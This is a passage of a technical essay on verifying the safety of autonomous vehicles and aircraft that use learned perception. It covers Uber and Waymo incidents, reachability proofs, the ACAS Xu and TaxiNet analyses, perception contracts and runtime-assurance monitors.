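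The software detected 1.2 seconds before the impact that a collision was imminent. It then waited one second before braking, because Uber had added a delay to prevent unnecessary emergency braking after false alarms. By the end of that second, it was too late to avoid her.

If a test had scored only whether the detector found an object in the road, the detector would have passed for most of this approach. The classifier, which was probably a learned component, was wrong. But engineers had written the rules that discarded the earlier positions and delayed the braking, and the same classifications might have been harmless under different rules. The car was driving normally in its lane, so the crash wasn't a case of closed-loop distribution shift. It supports testing the components together, which is a broader point than the one about feedback.

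The NTSB named the safety operator's inattention, not the software, as the probable cause, because she was looking at her phone instead of the road. It listed Uber's poor safety management among the contributing factors. As with the pilot and the landing display in Balduzzi and colleagues' work, the safety of the whole system depended on a person noticing the error.

### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's cars carry passengers without a human driver, so their failures show more directly whether offline scores and component tests predict behaviour on the road. Waymo has to report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Recalls for these defects are usually software updates that don't require taking the car to a garage.

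In May 2026 Waymo recalled its software over flooded roads. The software had recognised the hazard and slowed the car, but the car kept going. If that description is complete, the software would have passed a test of flood detection alone, because it detected the flooding correctly but responded wrongly.

The June 2026 recall over freeway work zones is less clear about the cause. It cites wrong priorities in the software's decisions, a failure to recognise the work zone, or both. These need different remedies, because more training images of cones won't help if the software detected the cones but gave more weight to something else.

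In the third case, a software remedy may not have worked. Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 because its cars could drive past stopped school buses, which is illegal in the US while children are getting on or off. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query because most of the reported school-bus incidents had come after the remedy. This doesn't prove that the update made the cars worse, because the fleet was growing and people may have reported incidents more often once the problem was known. But the incidents continued after the update, despite whatever tests Waymo ran before releasing it.

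Public filings rarely show whether a learned component was at fault. They describe what the vehicle did, usually in a few sentences, but not what each network output in the seconds before. They also don't normally include the software's offline scores. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a better offline score would have predicted any of these failures, and the recalls can't count as evidence for or against learned perception in particular.

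### Crash rates

It is also hard to tell from the recalls how often Waymo's cars crash. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, compared 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver up to January 2025 with human driving in the same areas. They found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious or fatal injuries. In Waymo's later figures, for 96 million miles up to June 2025, the reduction was 91% for these crashes and 80% for crashes with any injury. Serious crashes are rare, so the estimates for them have wide margins of error, and there were far too few miles to compare deaths.

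The difference is large even with these margins. It is also a closed-loop result. The cars met real traffic in situations that their own driving had helped to create, and no score on recordings provides comparable evidence.

But a crash rate measures the whole service, including its maps, its choice of roads, its written safety rules and the staff who assist the cars remotely. It can show that this system has handled the perception networks' errors, but not that the networks are reliable. The figures also stop at June 2025, before the 2026 recalls. Waymo didn't open freeway trips to the public until November 2025, so these miles provide little evidence about freeway work zones, and every update since June 2025 has changed the software.

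A car could have a low crash rate even if it handled every encounter with a stopped school bus badly. Like the mean error of estimator B, the crash rate weights each situation by how often it occurs, and a car meets a stopped school bus on a tiny fraction of its miles. Most illegal passes also don't end in a collision.

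## Can the closed loop be proved safe before deployment?

Engineers can complete a mathematical proof of safety before the vehicle moves, and unlike a crash rate or a simulator score, the proof covers every state in a specified set, including the rare ones. But it requires a mathematical description of everything in the loop, and nobody has one for how a camera's images depend on the real world.

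### Proofs about the network and proofs about the loop

Many published proofs cover only open-loop properties, which limit a network's output for a given range of inputs. In one standard example, researchers check that the network in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, commands a turn if an intruder is directly ahead and approaching.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, point out that such properties don't prove that the aircraft will miss each other. Whether they do also depends on how the aircraft responds to the command, and the network may change its advice a second later.

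### Reachability analysis, step by step

The usual method for the whole loop is *reachability analysis*, which computes where the plant could be after each step:

1. Start with a set of states, such as all positions between −1 and 1.
2. Find limits on the commands that the controller can give anywhere in that set.
3. Apply the dynamics to every state in the set with every command within those limits. The result contains all possible next states.
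4. Check whether the new set touches the unsafe set. If not, repeat from step 2.

The computed set is usually an *over-approximation*, meaning it is larger than the true reachable set. Over-approximation can make a safe system look unsafe, but not the reverse.

The plant from the two-estimator example shows how quickly the excess can grow. Its rule is x(t+1) = 1.1 × x(t) + u(t), and with exact estimates the command u is −0.6 times x, so the state halves at every time step. Suppose x starts between −1 and 1 and the unsafe set begins at 1.5 in either direction. The commands then lie between −0.6 and 0.6, so step 3 gives a limit of 1.1 + 0.6 = 1.7, and the proof fails at the first time step even though the true limit is 0.5. The calculated limit is too high because it combines the state 1 with the command 0.6, which the controller gives only when the state is −1.

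Splitting the starting set reduces this error, because the states in a small piece all receive similar commands. In the piece from 0.8 to 1, for example, the commands range from −0.6 to −0.48, so the upper limit after one step is 1.1 − 0.48 = 0.62. The table shows the largest distance from zero after several steps.

| Steps | True limit | Computed, one piece | Computed, ten pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
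| 1 | 0.50 | 1.70 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 4.91 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 14.20 | 1.45 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 24.14 | 2.43 |

Dividing the range into ten pieces is enough to prove safety for five steps, and a hundred pieces are enough for nine. With four state variables, dividing each range into ten produces 10,000 pieces in total, and dividing each into a hundred produces 100 million.

A better remedy is to track how the command depends on the state. Suppose analysis shows that the network's command is always within 0.05 of −0.6x. The next state is then within 0.05 of 0.5x, so every state between −1 and 1 moves to a state between −0.55 and 0.55. Since this new set lies inside the starting set, the starting set is invariant, and the proof covers any number of steps. Modern tools compute such linear bounds for real networks, but the bounds get looser as the input set grows, so the tools still have to split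 the input set into smaller pieces.

A *barrier certificate* proves safety without tracking the set of reachable states through time. It is a function B that assigns a number to each state. B must be zero or negative at every starting state, positive at every unsafe state, and decreasing along the plant's motion wherever it equals zero. The plant could reach an unsafe state only if B rose above zero, and the last condition prevents that however long the system runs.

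In *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (2018), Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues found such a function for a simulated car that a neural network steers along a path. They fitted a candidate function to simulated drives and used a solver to search for states that break the conditions. Whenever the solver found one, they simulated a drive from that state and fitted a new candidate. The method handled networks with a thousand neurons, but these received the car's exact distance and angle from the path instead of an image. The car may still be safe if the search finds no such function.

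### Searching backwards from a collision

ACAS Xu originally took its advice from a large table, which engineers compressed about a thousandfold into 45 small neural networks. Once a second, one of the networks receives the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft and outputs advice to do nothing or to turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. Bak and Tran defined a near-collision as the aircraft being less than 500 feet (about 150 metres) apart horizontally with no vertical separation left.

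They made the task easy for the networks by assuming perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed. Then they worked backwards:

1. Divide all near-collision states into small cells.
2. For each cell and each possible command, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Round those earlier states to a grid, run the networks on the grid values, and keep only the states where the networks would have given that command.
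4. Repeat until no states are left, which clears the cell, or until the aircraft are so far apart that the system would not yet have been active. In that case, there is a path from a permitted start to a near-collision.

Rounding leaves a finite list of inputs, so the computer can run the networks on each one without analysing what happens inside them. The first search, with about 1.27 million cells, usually found a failure in less than a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed the starting states without rounding, the original networks also led to near-collisions.

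In one case, a fast intruder approaches a slow aircraft. The networks command a turn as soon as the intruder comes within their range of about 18.5 km, but the aircraft is too slow to get out of the way. The networks could still pass a check that they react to an approaching intruder. In another case, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path, and the networks turn it back, causing a near-collision that would not have happened without the system.

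In a third case, the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near-collision. At that moment, the angle to the intruder passes from −180 to 180 degrees, which are the same direction but opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

Random simulation would have missed many of the failures. In encounters where the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulations produced 17 near-collisions on average. In encounters where the vertical separation changed, the average was 0.07, so a developer would most likely have found none. The backward search found a near-collision of this second kind at an ownship speed of 964 feet per second, while 150 million random simulations produced none above 343 feet per second.

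Bak and Tran obtained a proof for a narrower range of speeds. When the aircraft's own speed was between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second (about 1,100 to 1,300 km/h), the search cleared all 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. But the proof applies only to the version with rounded inputs. The original networks could still fail on values between the grid points, so an operator who wanted the guarantee would have to fly the rounded version. The proof also checks for near-collisions only once a second, and two aircraft closing at 2,400 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in less than half a second. Bak and Tran say the method could be extended to cover the time between checks.

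The analysis concerns an early prototype, so its failures may not occur in later versions of ACAS Xu.

### What changes when the input is an image?

The ACAS Xu networks' inputs can be calculated from the positions and speeds of the two aircraft using simple geometry. But if the controller uses a camera, step 2 of reachability analysis needs every image the camera could produce from a set of states, and no equation gives those images.

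In simple scenes, researchers can write a geometric model instead. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) divides the image into objects and describes how each one moves with the state. In a two-link robot arm, the first link rotates with its joint, while the second rotates with its own joint and shifts with the end of the first. If the first joint's angle is between 45 and 50 degrees, for example, the method calculates the lowest and highest value each pixel could have. It then combines the objects into one image and passes these limits through the controller and the dynamics.

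The limits contain every image the geometry allows, which a learned model of the camera can't guarantee. But the researchers tested the method on simple simulated tasks such as balancing a pole, where a program draws the picture from a few known shapes. Applying it to a street scene would require a description of every pedestrian, shadow and reflection.

### From an error table to a probability

Another option is to leave out the images and use measured error rates. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, did this for TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. From a camera image, TaxiNet estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it is pointing. The researchers ran it on 11,108 images and compared its estimates with the truth. These are the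 results for heading:

| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

They made a similar table for position, with five zones from far left to far right. Then they combined both tables with a simple controller and a simple model of the aircraft's motion. The result is a *Markov chain*, a set of states in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present one.

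The most likely way to leave the taxiway within three moves shows how the calculation works. The aircraft starts in the centre, pointing straight. TaxiNet gets the position right on 84.2% of such images and wrongly estimates a left heading on 30.4%. The controller turns right when both happen, with a probability of 0.842 × 0.304 = 0.256. Images on which TaxiNet places the aircraft too far left add about 0.01, bringing the total probability of a right turn to 0.266.

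The aircraft is now right of centre and pointing right. By the same method, the probability that the controller keeps it on this heading instead of turning it back is 0.199, which takes it to the far right. There the probability of another failure to turn back is 0.172, and the aircraft then leaves the taxiway. The probability of the whole path is

0.266 × 0.199 × 0.172 ≈ 0.009

or about 0.9%. Other paths add almost nothing in three moves. Adding up all paths over nine moves in the published model gives about 7%. (These figures describe a coarse model with 15 combinations of position and heading, not Boeing's aircraft.)

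Multiplying the three probabilities assumes that errors are independent from one image to the next. If they instead depend on the lighting, and the lighting stays the same throughout the run, the error tables are consistent with 17.2% of lighting conditions causing all three wrong decisions. The aircraft would leave the taxiway every time in those conditions, so the probability would be about 17% instead of 0.9%. The tables are also consistent with no lighting condition causing all three, in which case this path would never occur. As with the obstacle detectors, the tables show how often errors happen but not how long they last.

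The model also treats errors in position and heading as independent. Păsăreanu and colleagues explain that a single table for both would remove this assumption. They also assume that the test images are representative and that conditions don't change over time.

The model also gives a probability of zero to errors that never appeared in the test. TaxiNet did not place the aircraft right of centre on any of the 398 images from the far left, but this only shows, with 95% confidence, that the probability of that error is below about 0.75%. The error would matter because the controller would probably turn left, off the taxiway. The researchers also calculated confidence intervals for the risk, but they left out errors they had not observed, and the calculation could not go beyond three moves within two hours.

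### Putting a learned camera in the proof

The third approach trains a network to imitate the camera. This *image generator* produces a picture from the state, and the proof treats the generator, the controller and the dynamics as one large function. Earlier generators also took random numbers as inputs to make their pictures more varied. A proof has to cover every value of these numbers, and so a much wider range of images than the camera would produce.

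In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) removed the random numbers, so their generator produces exactly one image for each state. They tested it on four simulated tasks with 96 × 96-pixel images. Each proof covered 20 steps, with a time limit of 400 seconds for tasks with two state variables and 800 seconds for tasks with four.

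| Task | Variables | Share of starting set decided |
|---|---|---|
| Driving a weak car up a hill | 2 | 99% |
| Swinging a pendulum | 2 | 96% |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | 92% |
| Braking behind a stopped vehicle | 4 | 44% |

"Decided" includes states from which the method proved that the system fails. The braking task, the one most like obstacle avoidance, had a small starting set, with the car 6 to 8 metres from the other vehicle, moving at 6 to 6.4 m/s, and with brakes of uncertain strength. The method still left more than half of this set undecided for a two-second drive.

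On average, the generator and the controller together caused 67% to 78% of the over-approximation, and the dynamics caused the rest. This affects how best to split the starting set. In the pole task, the cart's speed hardly affects whether the pole falls, but it changes where the cart appears in later images, and so what the controller does. A rule that splits the variables most relevant to safety rarely splits the speed, and it left 63% of the set undecided. Geng and colleagues instead simulate a run from each half of a possible split and choose the split that changes the controller's actions most. This left 8% undecided.

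Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett studied a larger braking problem in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026). Their simulated car starts at up to 30 m/s, up to 60 metres from a stationary obstacle, and the proof covers up to 11.9 seconds. They divided the starting states into 10,000 cells and combined random simulation with forward and backward reachability analysis. For grey images, they used an existing generator with random inputs. For colour images, they trained a new one whose only extra input is the height of the sun, so that every value corresponds to a real lighting condition.

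| Images and method | Proved safe | Shown unsafe | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, best earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey, new method | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, new method | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

A cell counts as unsafe if the car hits the obstacle from at least one starting state in it. Most unsafe cells probably don't reflect a fault in perception, because even at its maximum braking of 7.93 m/s², the car can't stop in time from about 32% of the starting states, for example from 20 metres away at 25 m/s.

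The researchers had not finished analysing the undecided colour cells, and estimate that doing so would bring the total to about 3,600 GPU-hours. That is a lot of computing for a problem with two state variables and images of 32 × 32 pixels.

The perception network also had to be simple enough for the method to analyse. For the colour images, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the benchmark's original type of network with a simpler one. In a separate test with a limit of 10 GPU-hours, they proved 120 cells safe with the simpler network and only 10 with one of the original type and size. But the simpler network's average distance error was 0.38 metres, compared with 0.17 metres for the other. A developer may have to choose between a more accurate network and one that is easier to prove safe.

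### What does such a proof cover?

Both proofs apply to a loop that contains the generator instead of the camera. For Akinwande and colleagues' colour images, the proof covers one simulated town with the sun at any height, but not rain or a different road. Geng and colleagues' generator produces only one image per state, so their proofs don't cover any variation in lighting.

The researchers measured how closely the generators match the camera, but they used a simulator as the camera. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the new colour generator scored 0.82 on unseen images and the grey generator scored 0.45. The one complete result in the table relies on the grey generator, the less faithful of the two. In Geng and colleagues' braking task, the car's path with the generator differed from its path with simulator images by an average of 4.5% of the range of each state variable.

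These are averages, and like estimator B's average error, they can hide large errors in a few states. For the proof to hold for the real car, engineers would need a limit on the generator's error at every state and in all conditions of use. Perception contracts are meant to set such a limit directly on the perception component's output.

Failures found in the analysis are easier to confirm on the real system than proofs of safety. If the analysis finds a starting state that leads to a collision, engineers can recreate it with the real camera, for example on a test track with a foam obstacle, and see whether the collision happens. With a proof of safety, there is no single case to check. Engineers can only test whether the generator matches the camera on a sample of real images, which brings back the sampling problems the proof was meant to avoid.

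## Can a perception component be given a specification that keeps the loop safe?

Engineers usually certify a machine part by part. They check that a part meets its specification, for example that a speed sensor's error stays below 1%, and prove that the rest of the machine is safe if it does. A perception network has no such specification, because nobody can write down which arrays of pixels contain a pedestrian.

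A *perception contract* avoids this problem by starting with a set of states that the car must stay in and working out, for each true state, which perception outputs would keep it there. Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares this to driving with an imprecise speedometer. If the reading is never off by more than 5 miles per hour, a driver can avoid speeding by keeping the reading at least 5 below the limit.

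### The two conditions

In the loop equation, h(x, e) is the perception output for state x in environment e. Let R be a set of safe states. A contract M gives a set of allowed outputs, M(x), for each state x in R. It has to meet two conditions:

1. *Conformance*: for every state in R and every environment under consideration, the real output h(x, e) lies in M(x).
2. *Correctness*: for every state in R, any output in M(x) leads to a command that keeps the next state in R.

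Conformance and correctness together make R an invariant set. While the car is in R, conformance puts the output in the allowed set, and correctness then puts the next state in R. The same argument applies at each later step, so the car stays in R.

Engineers can prove correctness without a model of the camera, because it depends only on the controller and the dynamics. Conformance depends on the camera, the network and the weather, and Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) accept in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* that nobody can prove it formally. They propose extensive testing instead.

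### How much error can a lane-keeping car tolerate?

The toy car from the start removes half of its estimated offset at each step. If d is the true offset and y the estimate, the next offset is d − 0.5y. Let R be the offsets from −1 to 1 metre, in a lane whose edges are 1.8 metres from the centre. Correctness requires

−1 ≤ d − 0.5y ≤ 1, or 2d − 2 ≤ y ≤ 2d + 2

| True offset (metres, positive to the right) | Allowed estimates | Allowed error |
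|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 to 2 | −2 to +2 |
| 0.5 | −1 to 3 | −1.5 to +2.5 |
| 1 | 0 to 4 | −1 to +3 |

At the centre, the estimate can be wrong by 2 metres in either direction. At the right-hand edge of R, it can be at most 1 metre too low, because a lower estimate would make the car steer further right, but it can be 3 metres too high, because that only makes the car steer back harder. The earlier calculation for this car used the tightest limit in the table, 1 metre, everywhere.

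The tolerance also depends on what the designer tries to prove. Suppose the car must never move further from the centre than it already is. When it is 1 centimetre to the right, the estimate must lie between 0 and 4 centimetres, so an error of 2 centimetres can break the rule. If the car may move freely within 0.25 metres of the centre and the rule applies only beyond that distance, the tolerable error at the centre rises to 0.5 metres.

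Astorga and colleagues needed the same kind of relaxation for a simulated electric vehicle that followed a 4-metre lane at about 10 km/h using LaneNet. They divided the vehicle's positions and headings into 40 regions and collected 24,144 images with known true states. Every training image kept the vehicle within the strict rule in 22 regions and within the relaxed rule in 30.

A program then searched for a contract in each region. A learning algorithm proposed a contract that covered all the estimates known to be safe, and a solver looked for an estimate that the contract allowed but that would break the rule. The solver returned each one it found to the learning algorithm as a counterexample. With the relaxed rule and a constant speed, one version of the program found contracts for 38 of the 40 regions. One of the published contracts is for a car 0.6 to 1.2 metres left of centre and pointing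 slightly back towards it. This contract is one-sided, like the last row of the table, and limits only the errors that make the car steer back too weakly.

These contracts don't prove that the vehicle is safe. In the other 10 regions, some training images broke even the relaxed rule. For example, when the car was near the edge and pointing away from the centre, LaneNet often failed and the controller drove off the road. The contracts for these 10 regions leave out the images that broke the rule, so the real network already violates those contracts. The solver also had to approximate some functions, and when it returned only false counterexamples, the researchers accepted the contract without a complete proof.

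### Building the error limit into the controller

A contract describes the errors that an existing controller can tolerate. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) instead assumes a known limit on the perception error and changes the controller to allow for it.

Their method builds on *control barrier functions*. Such a function gives each state a safety margin, which is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. The controller may let the margin shrink, but only slowly when little of it is left. For a robot driving towards a wall, the margin could be the distance to the wall. If it may shrink by at most half its current value per second, the robot's speed limit is

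speed ≤ 0.5 × distance

which gives 5 m/s at 10 metres and 0.5 m/s at 1 metre. If the distance estimate can be wrong by up to ε metres, the robot has to assume that the wall is that much closer:

speed ≤ 0.5 × (estimate − ε)

With ε = 1, the limit at an estimated 10 metres falls to 4.5 m/s, and the robot stops when the estimate reaches 1 metre.

The general condition, which defines a *measurement-robust control barrier function*, is

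rate of change of margin − ε × (a + b × size of command) ≥ −α × margin

with the margin and its rate of change calculated at the estimated state. The constant α sets how fast the margin may shrink, and a and b describe how much the other terms can vary between nearby states. For the robot, α and a are 0.5 and b is zero, because a given speed has the same effect at any distance. When the effect of a command depends on the state, b is positive and the condition penalises strong commands, since the controller can't be sure what they will do.

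At each step, a filter chooses the command that meets the condition and is closest to the ordinary controller's command. If ε is too large, there may be no command that meets the condition. A practical version of the filter then allows a small violation, which weakens the guarantee.

Dean and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. They trained a simple model on 800 labelled images to estimate the Segway's position and tilt from a fixed camera, and set the assumed error limit, ε, to 0.2. From the same starting state, the Segway left the safe set with an ordinary filter and stayed inside it with the robust one. This is only one pair of runs, and the largest error in the robust run was 0.201, just above the limit, so the theory didn't strictly cover that run.

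### Where should developers collect data?

The same condition gives the largest tolerable error at each state. This tolerance is greater where commands strongly affect the margin, or where the plant would stay safe without any commands. Developers can use it to decide how many training images they need from each part of the safe set.

Suppose the estimator's error at a state is at most 0.05 + 1/√n, where n is the number of training images from nearby states. Where the loop tolerates an error of 0.25, it needs more than 25 nearby images. Where it tolerates only 0.1, it needs more than 400. (Dean and colleagues use a formula of this kind as a simplified model of learning.)

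Recordings of normal driving tend to have the opposite distribution, because most images come from near the centre of the lane, where the toy car tolerates the largest errors. The Segway images came from an even grid, so the experiment didn't test this advice.

### Why must the limit hold at every state?

Estimator B showed that an estimator can have a low average error and still make dangerous errors in some region. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (Dean and Recht, 2020) gives a more extreme example, in which the danger comes from a single bad point inside the tested range.

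The plant from the two-estimator example follows the rule x(t+1) = 1.1 × x(t) + u(t). The controller sends −0.6 times the estimate, plus an extra command when an operator wants to move the state. Suppose the estimator returns zero when the state is 0.5, at least 1, or at most −1, and is exact everywhere else.

The operator wants to move the state from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.7. An extra command of 0.5 completes the first move. The second needs only 0.45, because the controller should halve the state to 0.25 by itself. But the estimator returns zero at 0.5, so the controller doesn't apply its usual correction of −0.3, and the state becomes 0.55 + 0.45 = 1. From then on every estimate is zero, and the state grows by 10% per step.

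With exact estimates, the state would never have left the tested range. Random test samples from that range would almost certainly miss the bad point, so the measured error would be zero. A real network is unlikely to fail at a single point, but it may fail in a region so small that no test sample lands in it.

To rule out such regions, Dean and Recht assume that each position produces a unique image and that images change gradually with position. They also assume that the dynamics are linear and known. They drive the plant to positions spread evenly over the region, label the images using a simple noisy sensor, and estimate new positions by averaging the labels of similar images. They prove that with enough data, the error stays below a limit throughout the region with high probability.

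The amount of data needed grows quickly with the number of state variables that affect the image. With p variables, halving the bound on the controller's shortfall from optimal performance takes 2^(p+4) times as many samples. That is 32 times as many for one variable, 128 for three and 1,024 for six. An aircraft's position and orientation require six variables, and fog and sunlight would in effect add more.

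### Correcting the estimates during a drive

A car can't check a perception contract while driving, because it has only an estimate of its true state. Miao and colleagues therefore use the contract in reverse, to estimate which states could have produced each output of the networks. The controller then acts on the riskiest of these states. If the estimated distance to the vehicle ahead is 20 metres but the true distance could be anything from 14 to 23, the controller uses 14.

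They tested this on the highway car in CARLA, with three roads, three controllers and six kinds of weather. With perfect perception, all 54 combinations ended safely. With YOLO and LaneNet, only the nine clear-weather runs ended safely. In the other 45, which had various amounts of fog and rain, the car left its lane or hit the vehicle ahead. The correction made 33 of these 45 runs (73%) safe, and the nine clear-weather runs stayed safe.

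On average, the corrected cars took 2.8% longer than cars with perfect perception to finish the 33 recovered scenarios, so the correction didn't work simply by making them stop or crawl.

The paper's newest references and its version of YOLO are from 2023. The experiments probably date from around then, which makes them weak evidence about how often current detectors fail in fog.

The guarantee requires that the estimated set always contains the true state. Miao and colleagues learned these sets from 5,000 samples, and on new data the sets contained the true state only 91.2% of the time. In all 12 scenarios that the correction failed to recover, they found times when the set missed the true state, and they attribute the failures to these misses. But at that rate, many of the recovered scenarios probably had misses too, and the paper doesn't compare the two groups.

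In the published results, success also depended strongly on the controller. The correction recovered all 15 unsafe scenarios with one controller, 12 with another and only 6 with the third. The networks and the correction were the same in each case, so a conformance rate for the perception component alone wouldn't have predicted this difference. Some controllers may have led the car into states where violations were more common, or they may have tolerated violations less well.

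The proof also assumes that a command safe for the riskiest state is safe for every less risky one. This is plausible for braking, since braking for a vehicle 14 metres away is also safe if the vehicle is actually 23 metres away. It is less plausible for steering, because if the car could be near either edge of the lane, the two possibilities are equally risky but need opposite commands. Miao and colleagues chose their measure of risk by trial and error to satisfy this assumption, but did not prove that it does.

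### Is conformance easier to establish than safety?

The main objection to perception contracts is that they leave the hardest part, conformance, to testing. Engineers can prove correctness with established methods, but they can check conformance only on data from the conditions they think to include. Miao and colleagues rely on experts to list the environmental factors that matter. If the list contains only fog, rain and darkness, a clean test result provides no evidence about low sun reflecting off a wet road. Estornell and colleagues' limits on pixel values could in principle help prove conformance, but only in scenes simple enough to describe geometrically.

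Supporters can reply that a contract reduces a vague question about safety to a single claim that testers can measure. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses contracts as specifications for testing learned components in case studies of vision-based aircraft landing.

This improves on an average score because Estimator B would fail a contract test on one sample from the right region, however rare that region was in the data. Conformance also covers every state in R, not just those that a particular policy visits, so testers can place the car in states they choose and compare the network's output with that of a precise positioning system. If the controller changes, engineers have to prove correctness again, but they can reuse the test images.

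A contract can also reveal faults that cause no failure in a test drive. In one of Astorga and colleagues' images, the car was in the right-hand lane of a three-lane road, but LaneNet detected only two lanes and placed it in the left one. At low speed the resulting command still kept the car within the rule, so a test of that drive would have passed. But the estimate violated the contract, because the same error would have broken the rule at higher speed.

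But the reply doesn't settle how much testing is enough. To show with 95% confidence in each of Astorga and colleagues' 40 regions that fewer than 0.1% of images violate the contract, testers would need about 3,000 independent images per region without a violation, or 120,000 in total. Repeating this for 20 kinds of weather would take 2.4 million images. At 20 frames a second, a violation rate of 0.1% still means one violation every 50 seconds on average, whereas the invariance proof allows none.

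One violation doesn't necessarily cause an accident. If the toy car drifts just beyond 1 metre, it still has almost 0.8 metres before it reaches the edge of the lane. But a violation rate doesn't show whether violations happen one at a time or in long runs.

Some methods are designed to give probabilistic guarantees. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2024) learn a set that contains the true value with high probability. Dixit and colleagues' calibration for the robot among chairs is a statistical counterpart to a contract, and its probability applies to a whole room instead of a single frame. The earlier method of Sun and colleagues uses such sets to search for a safe controller. If it finds none, it lists the perceived states that prevented it from finding one, so developers can see where perception has to improve.

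Obstacle detection is harder to specify than lane position because it depends on more than one frame. At 20 m/s, the example car needs 33 metres to stop and travels 2 metres between frames. A contract for single frames could let its detector miss a pedestrian at 50 metres, but not at 34, because by the next frame the car would be too close to stop. Detector A would break this contract on 10% of the images taken at 34 metres, even though it almost never misses an obstacle in every one of the 13 frames. A more useful contract might require at least three detections before the car has to brake. Astorga and colleagues leave contracts for sequences of frames to future work.

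## Can a monitor and a simpler backup controller carry the safety argument?

Perception contracts still require engineers to show that a learned component meets a specification. *Runtime assurance* instead leaves the learned component unproved and surrounds it with simpler parts that engineers can prove correct. A monitor checks the vehicle's situation as it moves and takes control from the learned component before an accident becomes unavoidable.

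F-16 fighters already have such a system, with a human pilot in place of the learned component. It works without any proof of how the pilot will behave. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a flight in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

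The same reasoning is attractive for neural networks. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a more complex main controller doesn't make the safety proof harder, and that engineers can change the controller without repeating the proof. A company could retrain its driving network every month and keep the same proof. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as limiting the learned controller's authority instead of making the controller fully verifiable.

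The best-known design of this kind is *Simplex*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. It has three parts:

- A high-performance controller drives most of the time. It may contain neural networks.
- A backup controller is simple enough to verify. It may do nothing except brake.
- A switching rule decides which of the two controls the vehicle.

### When must the backup take over?

The monitor has to switch to the backup controller while the backup can still keep the vehicle safe. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but which no controller can save. Engineers therefore work out a *recovery region*, the states from which the backup can always avoid unsafe states, and the monitor has to switch before the vehicle leaves this region.

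The example car travels at 20 m/s and needs 33 metres to stop. If the monitor takes 0.5 seconds to detect an obstacle and apply the brakes, the car travels another 10 metres, so the monitor has to detect the obstacle at 43 metres. If the obstacle becomes visible at 60 metres, this delay reduces the number of camera frames available from 13 to about 8.

If the monitor can't detect obstacles that far away, the car has to drive more slowly. Bansal, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing*, give the highest safe speed as

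speed = √((a × L)² + 2 × a × D) − a × L

where a is the braking deceleration, L the monitor's longest delay and D the distance at which it is certain to detect an obstacle. With a = 6 m/s², L = 0.5 seconds and D = 33 metres, the limit is about 17 m/s.

Engineers can calculate the recovery region in advance, but for a complex vehicle the region they can prove recoverable is often much smaller than the real one, so the backup takes over earlier than necessary. Alternatively, an onboard computer can repeatedly simulate the backup manoeuvre and switch to the backup just before the manoeuvre would no longer work. Auto GCAS does this, using a digital map of the terrain. The simulation has to be accurate, which gets harder the longer the manoeuvre lasts.

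Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, enlarge the safe region by giving a mobile robot several backup controllers and combining their regions to suit the situation. They report that the robot stayed safe when they injected faults and when a controller trained by behaviour cloning was driving.

### Changing a command only as far as necessary

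Safety filters, such as the one Dean and colleagues used on the simulated Segway, adjust the main controller's command instead of replacing it. If the controller commands 3 m/s as a robot drives towards a wall, and the limit there is 2 m/s, a filter reduces the speed to 2 m/s, whereas a Simplex design whose backup only brakes would stop the robot.

The filter can choose any safe command, so it may allow the vehicle into states from which one fixed backup manoeuvre would fail, but it has to solve an optimisation problem at every step. Hobbs and colleagues say that filters avoid *chatter*, the abrupt changes of command that switching can cause, while Jäger and colleagues list chatter as a drawback of filters. Whether a filter chatters may depend on its implementation, since a filter with a coarse time step can overshoot its limit and then overcorrect.

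### A monitor that relies on the same perception

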